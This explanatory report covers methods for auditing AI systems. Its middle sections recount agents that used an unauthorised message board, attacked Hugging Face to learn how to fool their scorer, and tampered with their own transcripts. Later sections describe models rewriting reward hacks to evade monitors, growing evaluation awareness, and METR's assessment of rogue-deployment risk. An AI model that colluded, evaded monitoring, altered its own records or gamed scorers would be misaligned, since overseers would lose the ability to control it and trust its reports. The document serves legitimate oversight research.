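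A second source of answers is often more useful. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) compares the answers a company gives auditors through a special interface with those its ordinary users receive. The screener's auditor could check the company's answers against the results that real applicants got.

Data from the auditors' interface and the public one may not match perfectly even if the company is honest. For instance, the auditors' interface might record applicants' gender while the public one shows only a résumé. The researchers guessed gender from the last letter of French first names and were right 94.2% of the time. At that rate, 127 comparisons would produce about seven mismatches from wrong guesses alone, so a much larger number would suggest manipulation.

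The method was tested on a model that predicted people's incomes and had an impact ratio of 0.24 for women. In the simulation, the company changed 32% of women's unfavourable results to favourable ones, which raised the apparent ratio to the legal guideline of 0.8. An auditor with 750 queries who cross-checked 127 of them had a 70% chance of detecting the changes. Cross-checking about 340 raised the chance to 100% but made the fairness estimate much less precise.

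The auditor must learn the normal rate of mismatches from an independent source, such as a census. A company that supplied this figure could inflate it so that its false answers looked like ordinary errors. The method also fails if the company recognises the auditor among its users and shows the auditor false results too.

During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found significant differences between the data from TikTok's official API and what appeared on its public site. Meta has also given researchers inconsistent data. Such differences show that the data are unreliable, but they don't prove deception because software faults may have caused them. In either case, an auditor with only one source would have missed the problem.

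### Lies by language models

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used conversations from Liars' Bench in which models judged whether simple statements, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", were true. Some conversations began with an instruction to answer truthfully and others with an instruction to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. Depending on its access, it also received a summary of the probabilities the model had given to the words of its reply, and activations from up to six depths in the network.

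With 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, the average AUROC was 0.90. With 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, it was 0.92, so thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. With 3,000 transcripts and access to that layer, it was 0.98. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

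The trade-off between access and data varied between models. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model, so full access added only 0.08 for Gemma but 0.21 for Mistral. Mistral's model was also the only one where more data could make up for missing hidden layers, and where deeper layers kept helping.

The lies in this task were also easy to check. Anyone who knows that Bishkek is a city can recognise the lie without a probe. Auditors have more need of a detector when only the model "knows" the truth, so the researchers tried the same probes on three other kinds of lie:

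- Models denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question after the user stated a harmful purpose.
- Models deliberately chose a wrong answer to such a question.
- Models described themselves as the opposite of how they normally do, for example as selfish instead of supportive.

With the most data and full access, the probe's average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. For deliberately wrong choices, it was 0.49 on Meta's Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. These replies were a single letter, so the probe had very little text to analyze.

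More access or data sometimes made the results worse. On deliberately wrong choices, the probe performed best when it had the word probabilities, and its performance declined modestly as it received hidden layers. For probes with hidden layers, more data helped or did no harm up to about 560 transcripts. Beyond that, they got better on familiar lies but worse on new ones. Making the probes larger continued to help a little.

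A likely explanation is that the probes had partly learned to recognise an instruction to lie. Their input did not include the instruction, but it influenced the activations they were given. On Llama, performance fell least for the false self-descriptions, and some of those conversations also contained an instruction to lie. An auditor who tested the probe only on familiar lies would see it improve with more access and data, but would not see that it was becoming less useful for other lies. Natarajan and colleagues' probes had a similar weakness.

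### What a regulator can infer

Two of the results are likely to hold elsewhere because they follow largely from the nature of the tasks. To measure selection rates, as New York City's law requires, auditors benefit more from seeing more decisions than from access to activations. And if a company may be giving false answers, an auditor who sees only those answers and doesn't independently know what they should be cannot use more queries to find out whether they are false. A regulator could then require access to the model's internals or secure a second source, such as records from users. The second source may be easier to get because the company doesn't have to reveal how its model works.

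These numbers are a poor basis for regulation. A rule that let companies provide 3,000 transcripts instead of access to a hidden layer might work for one language model and fail for another, as the difference between Gemma and Mistral suggests. The first two tasks also used artificial data and tiny classifiers with five inputs, which are far simpler than most commercial systems.

The researchers describe their results as lower bounds, because a better-designed probe might achieve more with the same resources. If access added nothing in an experiment, a regulator can't conclude that the information was worthless, because this particular probe may have failed to use it. But the main charts make the probe look better than it would in an audit. The researchers ran each combination 64 times with different random choices and charted the run that scored best on the test data. An auditor gets one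 attempt and doesn't have the answers needed to pick the best run.

Real auditors also lack the data used to train these probes. The probe in the fairness task was trained on more than a thousand similar classifiers whose gaps were already known, and the one in the manipulation task on about as many classifiers, with every answer labelled as honest or false. An auditor of a commercial screener has one system and no such labels. They could train a probe on stand-in models, but the benefit of access would then depend on how closely those models resembled the screener.

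The study's measure of computing power is also narrow, because it counts only the parameters in the probe, which takes little computation to run. It leaves out the computation needed to run the audited model, which for Llama required at least two large graphics processors, and to train all the probes. The fairness experiment alone took about 1,930 processor-hours. A regulator therefore can't use the curves to work out how much money an auditor needs.

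In these experiments, "more access" only meant reading more of the model's internal values. The finding that deeper layers added little is therefore not evidence against letting auditors fine-tune a model, alter its activations or inspect its training data. The auditor also knew in advance what to look for, whereas the teams in the auditing game of Marks and colleagues had to find out what was wrong with the model.

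Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. They suggest that researchers could extend their method to internal documents, deployment logs and the length of an audit, but they did not test these or interviews. A regulator therefore cannot use their results to justify accepting more queries in place of an engineer's testimony, or a company's documents in place of access to its model.

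## Reading and counting transcripts of AI agents

Suppose the hiring company replaces the screener with an AI agent that opens each application, searches the web, makes notes and decides. Each run produces a transcript of the agent's messages and actions and, if the developer discloses it, the agent's written reasoning. An auditor can read one transcript as closely as an interview, or count how many of 10,000 transcripts contain a certain behaviour.

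Auditors usually both read and count transcripts. An auditor might read fifty transcripts without looking for anything in particular and notice that the agent sometimes searches for applicants' family photos, which its instructions forbid. The auditor then defines the behaviour, labels some transcripts by hand, has other people or a language model label the rest, and counts how many show it. Afterwards, the auditor reads more transcripts, because the count doesn't show why the agent ran those searches or whether the labels are correct.

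### Agreement between coders

The definition has to cover borderline cases, such as a run in which the agent planned a forbidden search but never carried it out, or one in which a family photo turned up in a search for something else. As with interviews, two people label the same material separately, which helps show whether the definition is clear enough.

| | Coder 2: yes | Coder 2: no | Total |
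|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: yes | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Coder 1: no | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The coders agree on 170 of the 200 transcripts, or 85%. But most runs don't contain the behaviour, so two people who mostly answered "no" would often agree by luck. Coder 1 says yes to 25% of the transcripts and coder 2 to 20%. If they handed out labels at random at those rates, both would say yes to 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of transcripts and no to 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%, so they would agree on 65%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement the coders covered:

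κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 0 means that the coders agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means that they always agreed. By a common rule of thumb, 0.57 is moderate. Raw agreement can be much more misleading than it is here. If the coders had disagreed on the same 30 transcripts and both answered "no" on the other 170, they would never have agreed that the behaviour was present, but raw agreement would still have been 85%, with a kappa of −0.07.

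Disagreement also affects the final count. The measured rate of the behaviour in these transcripts is 15% if both coders must say yes, and 30% if one is enough. The usual remedy is for the coders to discuss the 30 disputed transcripts, tighten the definition and label a fresh set. Relabelling the old set would be a weak test of the new definition, because the coders have already settled those cases. A high kappa shows only that the coders label the transcripts similarly, and they may share a misunderstanding.

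### Errors of automated labelling

Most auditors can't pay people to read 10,000 long transcripts, so they use keyword searches or language models for most of the labelling. Inspect Scout, an open-source tool developed with the UK AI Security Institute, can compare a model's labels with human labels for the same transcripts. Docent, from the research nonprofit Transluce, links its findings to the passages they are based on so that a person can check them. With either tool, the auditor still has to label transcripts or check findings by hand.

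A labeller that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 runs contain a forbidden search. A language model flags 95% of those runs (its sensitivity, or true positive rate) and leaves 95% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Forbidden search | No forbidden search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |
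| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The model flags 6.8% of the runs, more than three times the true share, and only 190 of the 680 flags, or 28%, are right. An auditor who knows both error rates can correct the total:

true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.068 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90 = 2%

But this correction depends heavily on the specificity. If it were 96%, the same number of flags would imply a true share of 3.1%, and at 94% it would imply 0.9%. Hand-labelling 200 runs without the behaviour would give the specificity only to within about three percentage points, which is far too imprecise for this correction.

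It is usually better for people to read the flagged runs, or a random sample of them. Missed cases are harder to find. If the auditor reads 300 of the unflagged runs and finds no forbidden search, probably fewer than 1% of the unflagged runs are missed cases, but that could still be about 90 runs. The auditor can therefore be fairly sure that the behaviour occurred at least 190 times, but much less sure of the upper limit.

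### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how they reconstructed these events, mostly from transcripts.

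Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was contracting with METR. During six days at OpenAI's offices, they investigated seven questions agreed with the company: which models were involved, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the nature of the test contributed to their behaviour.

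The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board, which contained about 1.2 million entries, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put the data together.

Even counting the messages required decisions about what to count. Agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces, and about 87% of the entries on the board were such pieces. Reassembled, the pieces formed about 6,000 files, alongside roughly 63,000 ordinary messages. In a chart of entries, the agents would therefore seem to do little but exchange files, although files were less than a tenth of the traffic when each was counted once. A second count, based on the transcripts, gave about 110,000 messages. Wijk and colleagues think that figure is too high, largely because it includes messages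 that agents tried and failed to post.

### Checking that the transcripts were complete

The investigators planned to spend two days on site. They returned twice because they had written in early drafts that they couldn't tell how much of the relevant activity they had seen.

| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI chose them | Result of the completeness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Searched for signs of the intrusion | None yet |
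| 5–6 August | The same set, about 285 in all | As above | Found the writers of 3 of 15 messages about the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in all | Added runs from the main period that referred to the message board | Found the writers of about 99 of 100 messages |

For the check, AI agents took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. In the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack, and the search found the transcripts for three of them. OpenAI later found the transcripts for six of the 15. With so few messages, the first result of 20% had a 95% interval from about 7% to 45%. OpenAI then repeated the check with around 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the set of transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

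After the third visit, the search matched 93 of 100 new messages to the exact actions that produced them, and probably identified the writers of another six. The investigators concluded that their transcripts included the agents behind "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That is the most likely reading, although one failure in a sample of 100 is also compatible with a share just under 95%. Many transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimated that they could read a little over 90% of the activity.

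This check was sound because it compared two separate records of the same events. It also changed the findings. The investigators first thought that "PHASEONE", a recurring term on the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. Once they had nearly all the transcripts, they learned that it was an agent's name.

The larger set still covers only agents that used the message board, so its percentages don't describe all the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. For example, more than 90% of one group of 533 agents quickly joined the attack, but every agent in that group had already been on the board for at least four hours.

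### Delegating the reading to AI

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens of ordinary English is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read. If every transcript had been that long, reading all 1,300 would have taken one person more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators instead gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used an estimated $400,000 of free OpenAI credits.

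The investigators ran twelve searches across the whole set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. In each search, the model listed relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated passages and some random ones and wrote up what they found. The investigators themselves read many messages and excerpts from many transcripts, but the AI agents had usually chosen those excerpts. The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had no time to read much of the output from three of the final searches.

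Wijk and colleagues call these AI analysts "often-unreliable". One left out a large amount of data when it made an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. One described a deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. When the investigators had a second AI agent review the case, it suggested that the first analyst had, if anything, made the act sound too concerning.

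That second opinion was of limited value, since two agents running on the same model are likely to make similar mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators warned this reliance on AI could weaken their work.

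The labelling had many of the problems that the invented examples above illustrate:

- **False alarms.** A keyword search for one rare type of automatic message returned 351 results, and Wijk and colleagues expect that most of them are wrong.
- **Unclear categories.** An AI agent divided the messages into 56 subcategories of work. The model that applied them was so poor at distinguishing two broad types of cheating that the investigators merged them in their charts.
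- **Sensitivity to definitions.** At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some related behaviour, put the figure at around 50%.
- **Missed cases.** The first search for deception did not pick up any of the successful tampering, which the investigators discovered only when they followed up its results.

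A dedicated search then found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators know the search missed several cases, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. All the alterations they found were small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones, and rereading a transcript can't reveal anything that an agent has successfully removed from it.

These misses also matter for behaviours the investigators rarely found. A search for agents trying to warn humans found between three and six that briefly considered it, and none that did it. This is good evidence that warnings were rare, but it would be stronger if the investigators had tested the search on transcripts known to contain a warning.

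The investigators did test their timeline this way. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so they estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test was also easier than the real task because the known times were often close together. OpenAI separately supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were accurate to within a few minutes.

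### How many agents worked for one coordinator

One agent on the board, a coordinator, handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to other agents. To estimate how many runs the coordinator had influenced, the investigators sampled 30 runs at random. In nine of them, the agent had received an assignment traceable to the coordinator.

Nine out of 30 is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 48%, or about 220 to 620 agents across the 1,300 transcripts. The sample is enough to show that the coordinator influenced a substantial minority of the agents, but not whether it influenced one in five or nearly half. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so the true figure could lie outside it if the analysis missed some chains of assignments or included some that didn't exist.

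The web version of Wijk and colleagues' report also charts the assignments given to 30 "randomly selected downstream agents". These appear to be a different 30, drawn only from agents that had received such assignments. The chart helps show how the work spread, but a reader who used it to estimate the share of agents the coordinator reached would conclude that it reached all of them.

A count of this kind also doesn't explain what the agents were trying to achieve. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra says she was wrong to assume, before the investigation, that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tasks. Their written reasoning suggested that most of them wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The number of attackers would have been the same either way, and the investigators could tell the two motives apart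 only by reading what the agents had written. Written reasoning may leave out some of what drives a model, but here it was consistent with the agents' messages and actions.

### Limits on access and publication

The investigators could not query the main model, an internal research system that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore could not rerun the test with different instructions to see whether the behaviour changed. They also could not retrieve records from OpenAI's systems themselves, although OpenAI gave them more data several times when they asked.

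OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report. It removed some figures and some details about how it trained the main model, and allowed at most 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The private version contained more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that the report notes any other redaction that was important to their conclusions. METR later worked at Anthropic on similar terms, which allowed it to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information.

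In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls the investigation a "third-party assessment". The investigators took no payment, but they accepted the credits and worked under an agreement with the company, so the investigation does not meet the strict definition of a third-party audit.

Critics thought the investigation was too small and its scope too narrow. The dates OpenAI set, 26 June to 13 July, excluded similar behaviour during training since May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The seven questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen or whether it was part of a wider pattern. Some critics argued that analysing the incident with a model involved in it would fail completely if such models were colluding, and asked why the investigators had not used another developer's model. Others refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI could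 edit it and would decide whether to invite the same people again.

Wijk and colleagues had acknowledged much of this in the report. They accepted that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors, but said an investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. On independence, they wrote that they knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their substantive claims. They also praised OpenAI for sharing more data and inviting them back when they found gaps.

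The narrow scope doesn't make the answers to the seven questions less reliable, but nobody can use them to judge how common such behaviour is at OpenAI. The concern about influence is harder to resolve. The investigators' admission is unusually frank, but readers can't tell which passages they softened, and thirty excerpts are far too few for anyone outside to repeat the counts. A month later, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

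Some critics wanted investigators who could act without being invited. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that experts have called for a new federal agency to investigate such incidents. An agency with legal powers could set its own dates and questions and decide what to publish. It would still have more text than its staff could read, so it would need AI analysts, and a set of transcripts labelled by people to measure how often those analysts are wrong.

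## Audits inside AI companies that combine interviews, records and tests

AI developers use their own agents to write code, run experiments and help train new models, often with fewer restrictions than the versions they sell. A transcript can show that one of these agents broke a rule, but not whether anyone at the company would have noticed in time to stop it. How well a company supervises its agents depends on the model, the software that monitors it and the employees who respond to the software's alerts.

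Suppose a developer says it would stop a harmful action by one of its agents before the action did damage. The monitoring software covers 95% of the agents' activity and flags 80% of the harmful actions in that activity, and employees deal with 70% of those flags in time. If harmful actions are equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity, the company stops 53% of them (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70), but an auditor who tested only the software would report 80%. An auditor needs system records to check the first figure, tests to check the second, and alert logs and interviews to check the third.

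Real figures can mislead in a similar way. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its agents' traffic went unmonitored. But the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the tests during which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated the later stages of its monitoring, in which software summarises the alerts and people review them. An auditor of those stages would have little to check except the logs and employees' accounts.

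### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) combines interviews, records and tests from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether the agents these companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without any human's knowledge or permission. It also asked how well such a group could withstand the companies' security and monitoring.

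Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how employees used them, how the company monitored them and how fast its research was progressing. METR collected some of this information through its own detailed questionnaire. It also tested these models and public ones, and drew on the companies' publications and other research. In a separate three-week exercise, a METR employee worked inside Anthropic and found several previously unknown weaknesses in its monitoring of agents.

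METR sorted the evidence as a detective might:

- **Means:** what harmful actions the agents were capable of.
- **Motive:** whether they might attempt such actions.
- **Opportunity:** whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

Auditors learn most about means from tests, about motive from transcripts and written reasoning, and about opportunity from information the company provides. A rogue deployment needs all three, so strong evidence about one does not make up for missing evidence about another. For example, a model that often cheats but loses track of its task after ten minutes of unsupervised work has a motive but lacks the means, while a very capable model on a securely isolated computer may have the means but no opportunity.

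METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. It did not report that a rogue deployment had occurred or estimate how likely one was. METR expected the agents' ability to sustain one to increase substantially in the following months, and it tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. The attack on Hugging Face that July, in which hundreds of agents worked together without permission, is consistent with that expectation.

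METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the exercise as the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development, but also acknowledges its limits. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information could be published. The companies had no right to approve the public report itself, which METR considers a real improvement on some earlier agreements. But any company could have withdrawn without any announcement at any time before approving its information for release. If companies with worse results are more likely to withdraw, a series of such reports will make the industry look safer than it is.

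The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR noted redactions only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

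These choices make the report poor evidence about which of the four companies supervises its agents worst, though it is still reasonable evidence about them as a group. A company's absence from a list of problems does not mean it had none. METR worked under agreements with the companies, so this was not a third-party audit in the strict sense.

### Judging a company by one tested model

METR assessed each company's use of AI as a whole, and Brundage and colleagues recommend the same approach for audits in general. Their reason is the risk of "abstraction errors". An auditor makes an abstraction error by examining one part of a company, or a simplified version of it, and treating the result as a verdict on the whole. The finding about the part may be perfectly true. This can happen in at least four ways:

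- The auditor tests the best-known model while a riskier one goes unexamined. Developers keep many versions, including unfinished models, research models, versions for particular customers and internal tools with more permissions than the public product.
- The company changes the system around the model. It might give the model a new tool, loosen a filter or send some users' requests to a different model, and the audit no longer describes what people use.
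- Each part is safe but the combination is not. A model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation but help with it in several harmless-looking pieces. The reverse also happens, when strong controls keep a worrying model fairly safe.
- The public product is secure but the computers that store the model's weights are not.

The first of these errors is easy to make even without dishonesty. If three of a company's 20 models lack an important safeguard, an auditor who picks one model at random has an 85% chance of missing the problem. If the company proposes its flagship model, which has had the most attention, the chance may be close to 100%.

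The hiring company's screener can lead to the same mistake. Its vendor might commission a careful audit of the software with the standard pass mark, and an employer might then raise the pass mark and add a filter for career breaks. The audit would still be accurate about the vendor's version, but it would not cover the employer's changes.

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to study a company's models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware records can reveal activity that nobody has mentioned. If a company's declared projects account for only 90% of the computing power its chips used, an auditor can ask what used the rest. But this check needs good records, and METR found that the four companies differed in how thoroughly they tracked their internal computing. Evidence about governance, such as who wrote a document and what that person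 stood to gain from it, helps the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence.

Narrow audits can still be useful. An auditor who tests one model's ability to assist with cyberattacks can answer that question well, but the auditor or a reader would be wrong to treat the answer as a conclusion about the whole company.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit of an advanced AI developer can support.

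| Level and duration | Access | Methods | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with written reasoning and output probabilities; control over safety filters; some internal information; key staff | Tests for dangerous abilities, a limited search for weaknesses, document review, interviews about who is responsible for what | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Well-hidden abilities, gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
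| AAL-2, moderate: at least several months | Grey-box access to important systems; samples of training and test logs; records of computing power, decisions and past incidents; staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests, looking for sandbagging, checking that the audited model is the one in use, comparing decisions with policy | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
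| AAL-3, high: several years | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; all relevant staff | Continuous automated monitoring, study of the models' internals, review of major decisions as managers make them | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, tampering with hardware before delivery |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident records from all infrastructure; physical sites at short notice; full access for several independent teams | Hardware checks, including taking sample chips apart; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

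The levels differ most in how much the auditor has to trust the company's statements. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on them. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor uses the company's documents as a guide but relies mainly on evidence gathered directly. The auditor might report that the company's test results were reproducible and that managers followed the rules for approving a release.

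Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 are suited to finding mistakes but are unlikely to uncover determined fraud. At AAL-3, most of the remaining doubt concerns sophisticated deception. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues compare it to the checks countries use to enforce arms control treaties, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI.

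In January 2026, they described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice in AI, but noted that some other industries would not call such work an audit. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of 2026. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. With enough investment, they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, though both dates were very uncertain. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an audit at either higher level several million dollars a year.

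METR's assessment of the four companies falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It went beyond AAL-1 by examining how whole companies used and monitored AI, but it fell short of AAL-2 because the assessment window was one month long and METR depended on the companies for much of its information about their safeguards.

The levels mainly record what auditors had to work with and what they did, so readers still have to judge how good the work was. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a similar concern about the access companies have promised.

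### Working inside the company

To reach AAL-2 or higher, auditors need to see systems that a company cannot easily show outsiders over the internet. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee has, usually while working in its offices. Charnock and colleagues describe how such assessments could work and recommend that developers begin hosting them now.

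The evaluators gather evidence in three ways. They test the company's live monitoring and the restrictions on its agents. They talk to the people who run these systems, watch demonstrations and attend meetings. They also read incident reports, agents' logs, board minutes and the company's own safety assessments. They can use each source to check the others. Suppose a company's policy requires staff to review serious alerts within an hour. The alert log might show that some alerts waited for two days, and an engineer might explain that nobody was on duty at weekends. Evaluators who read only the policy would miss the delays, and they would need the engineer's explanation to know what to fix.

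Charnock and colleagues want assessments to cover, at a minimum, how a company monitors its internal agents, how it restricts what they can do, and whether its models are aligned (roughly, whether they pursue the goals their developers intend).

Monitoring needs outside scrutiny partly because the companies' own figures depend on how they test. Anthropic tried its training monitors on known examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in its task, and the monitors reliably detected about 90%. Anthropic then let a model rewrite the detected examples repeatedly while reading the monitor's reasoning. About 40% of the examples it tested this way fell below the threshold for a serious alert. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard. An embedded evaluator could design a test of intermediate difficulty and run it on the working system.

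Auditing a model's alignment requires access during training because a finished model may show no trace of an earlier problem. While OpenAI was training its model o3, the share of cases in which the model wrote about being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. A model may later stop writing such thoughts but keep the tendency behind them. Charnock and colleagues also cite a model that Anthropic trained to seek rewards. It was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, but Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in it. An evaluator with access to the training process can test versions of a model saved at different stages and inspect the tasks on which it was rewarded.

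Besides keeping sensitive material in the building, working on site has practical advantages:

- Evaluators study the real systems, whereas a copy made for outsiders may be inaccurate and soon goes out of date.
- They can follow up a surprising answer the same day.
- They may find a weakness before it causes an incident. If an incident happens anyway, the contracts and permissions for investigating it already exist.

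The evidence for these advantages comes mainly from METR's three weeks at Anthropic and the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Both produced findings that an outsider would have struggled to reach. But both were short and narrow, and nobody has compared embedded evaluators with equally skilled remote ones who had the same documents.

### Risks and terms

An outside evaluator with an employee's access will learn things unrelated to safety, such as how a company trains its models or what it plans to release. Developers can log what evaluators open, escort them and limit what they take off site. Bank supervisors work under similar restrictions. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank gives the inspectors a lockable office and read-only access to the relevant systems. American bank examiners in some senior positions must wait a year before taking paid work at a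 bank they supervised.

Some of these precautions weaken the evidence. Employees may be less candid if a colleague is escorting the evaluator, or may move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluator can't read. If the company controls the evaluator's notes, it can see which questions worry the evaluator.

Companies face legal risks too. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. An AI developer that lets evaluators in may likewise end up with documents that litigants could use against it, while a competitor that refuses all scrutiny avoids this risk. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear the risk of embarrassing findings, since an assessment that could never embarrass them would provide no assurance.

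**Duration and timing.** A fixed period is easy to plan, but the evaluators may run out of time just as they find something. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence because internal systems change quickly. US regulators station at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and keep staff permanently on site at the largest banks. Evaluators who spend years among the same colleagues may become reluctant to criticise them, so other members of their organisation should review the findings. If assessments are only occasional, a company that chooses the dates can invite evaluators when it expects a good result, and one that knows the schedule can prepare. Surprise visits avoid both problems but are hard to combine with security checks and escorts.

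**Access and independence.** Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, such as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. If the company refuses a request, it should give a specific reason. Evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The company should promise not to sue them for testing within the agreed limits.

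**Publication and follow-up.** Evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every three months and have the final say over its text. The company could redact sensitive information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Evaluators should state in the report whether any redaction affects its conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond to the recommendations. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body. As the practice develops, they would also go to a government agency in exceptional cases.

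### Promises, pilots and the dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to host outside evaluators and give them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

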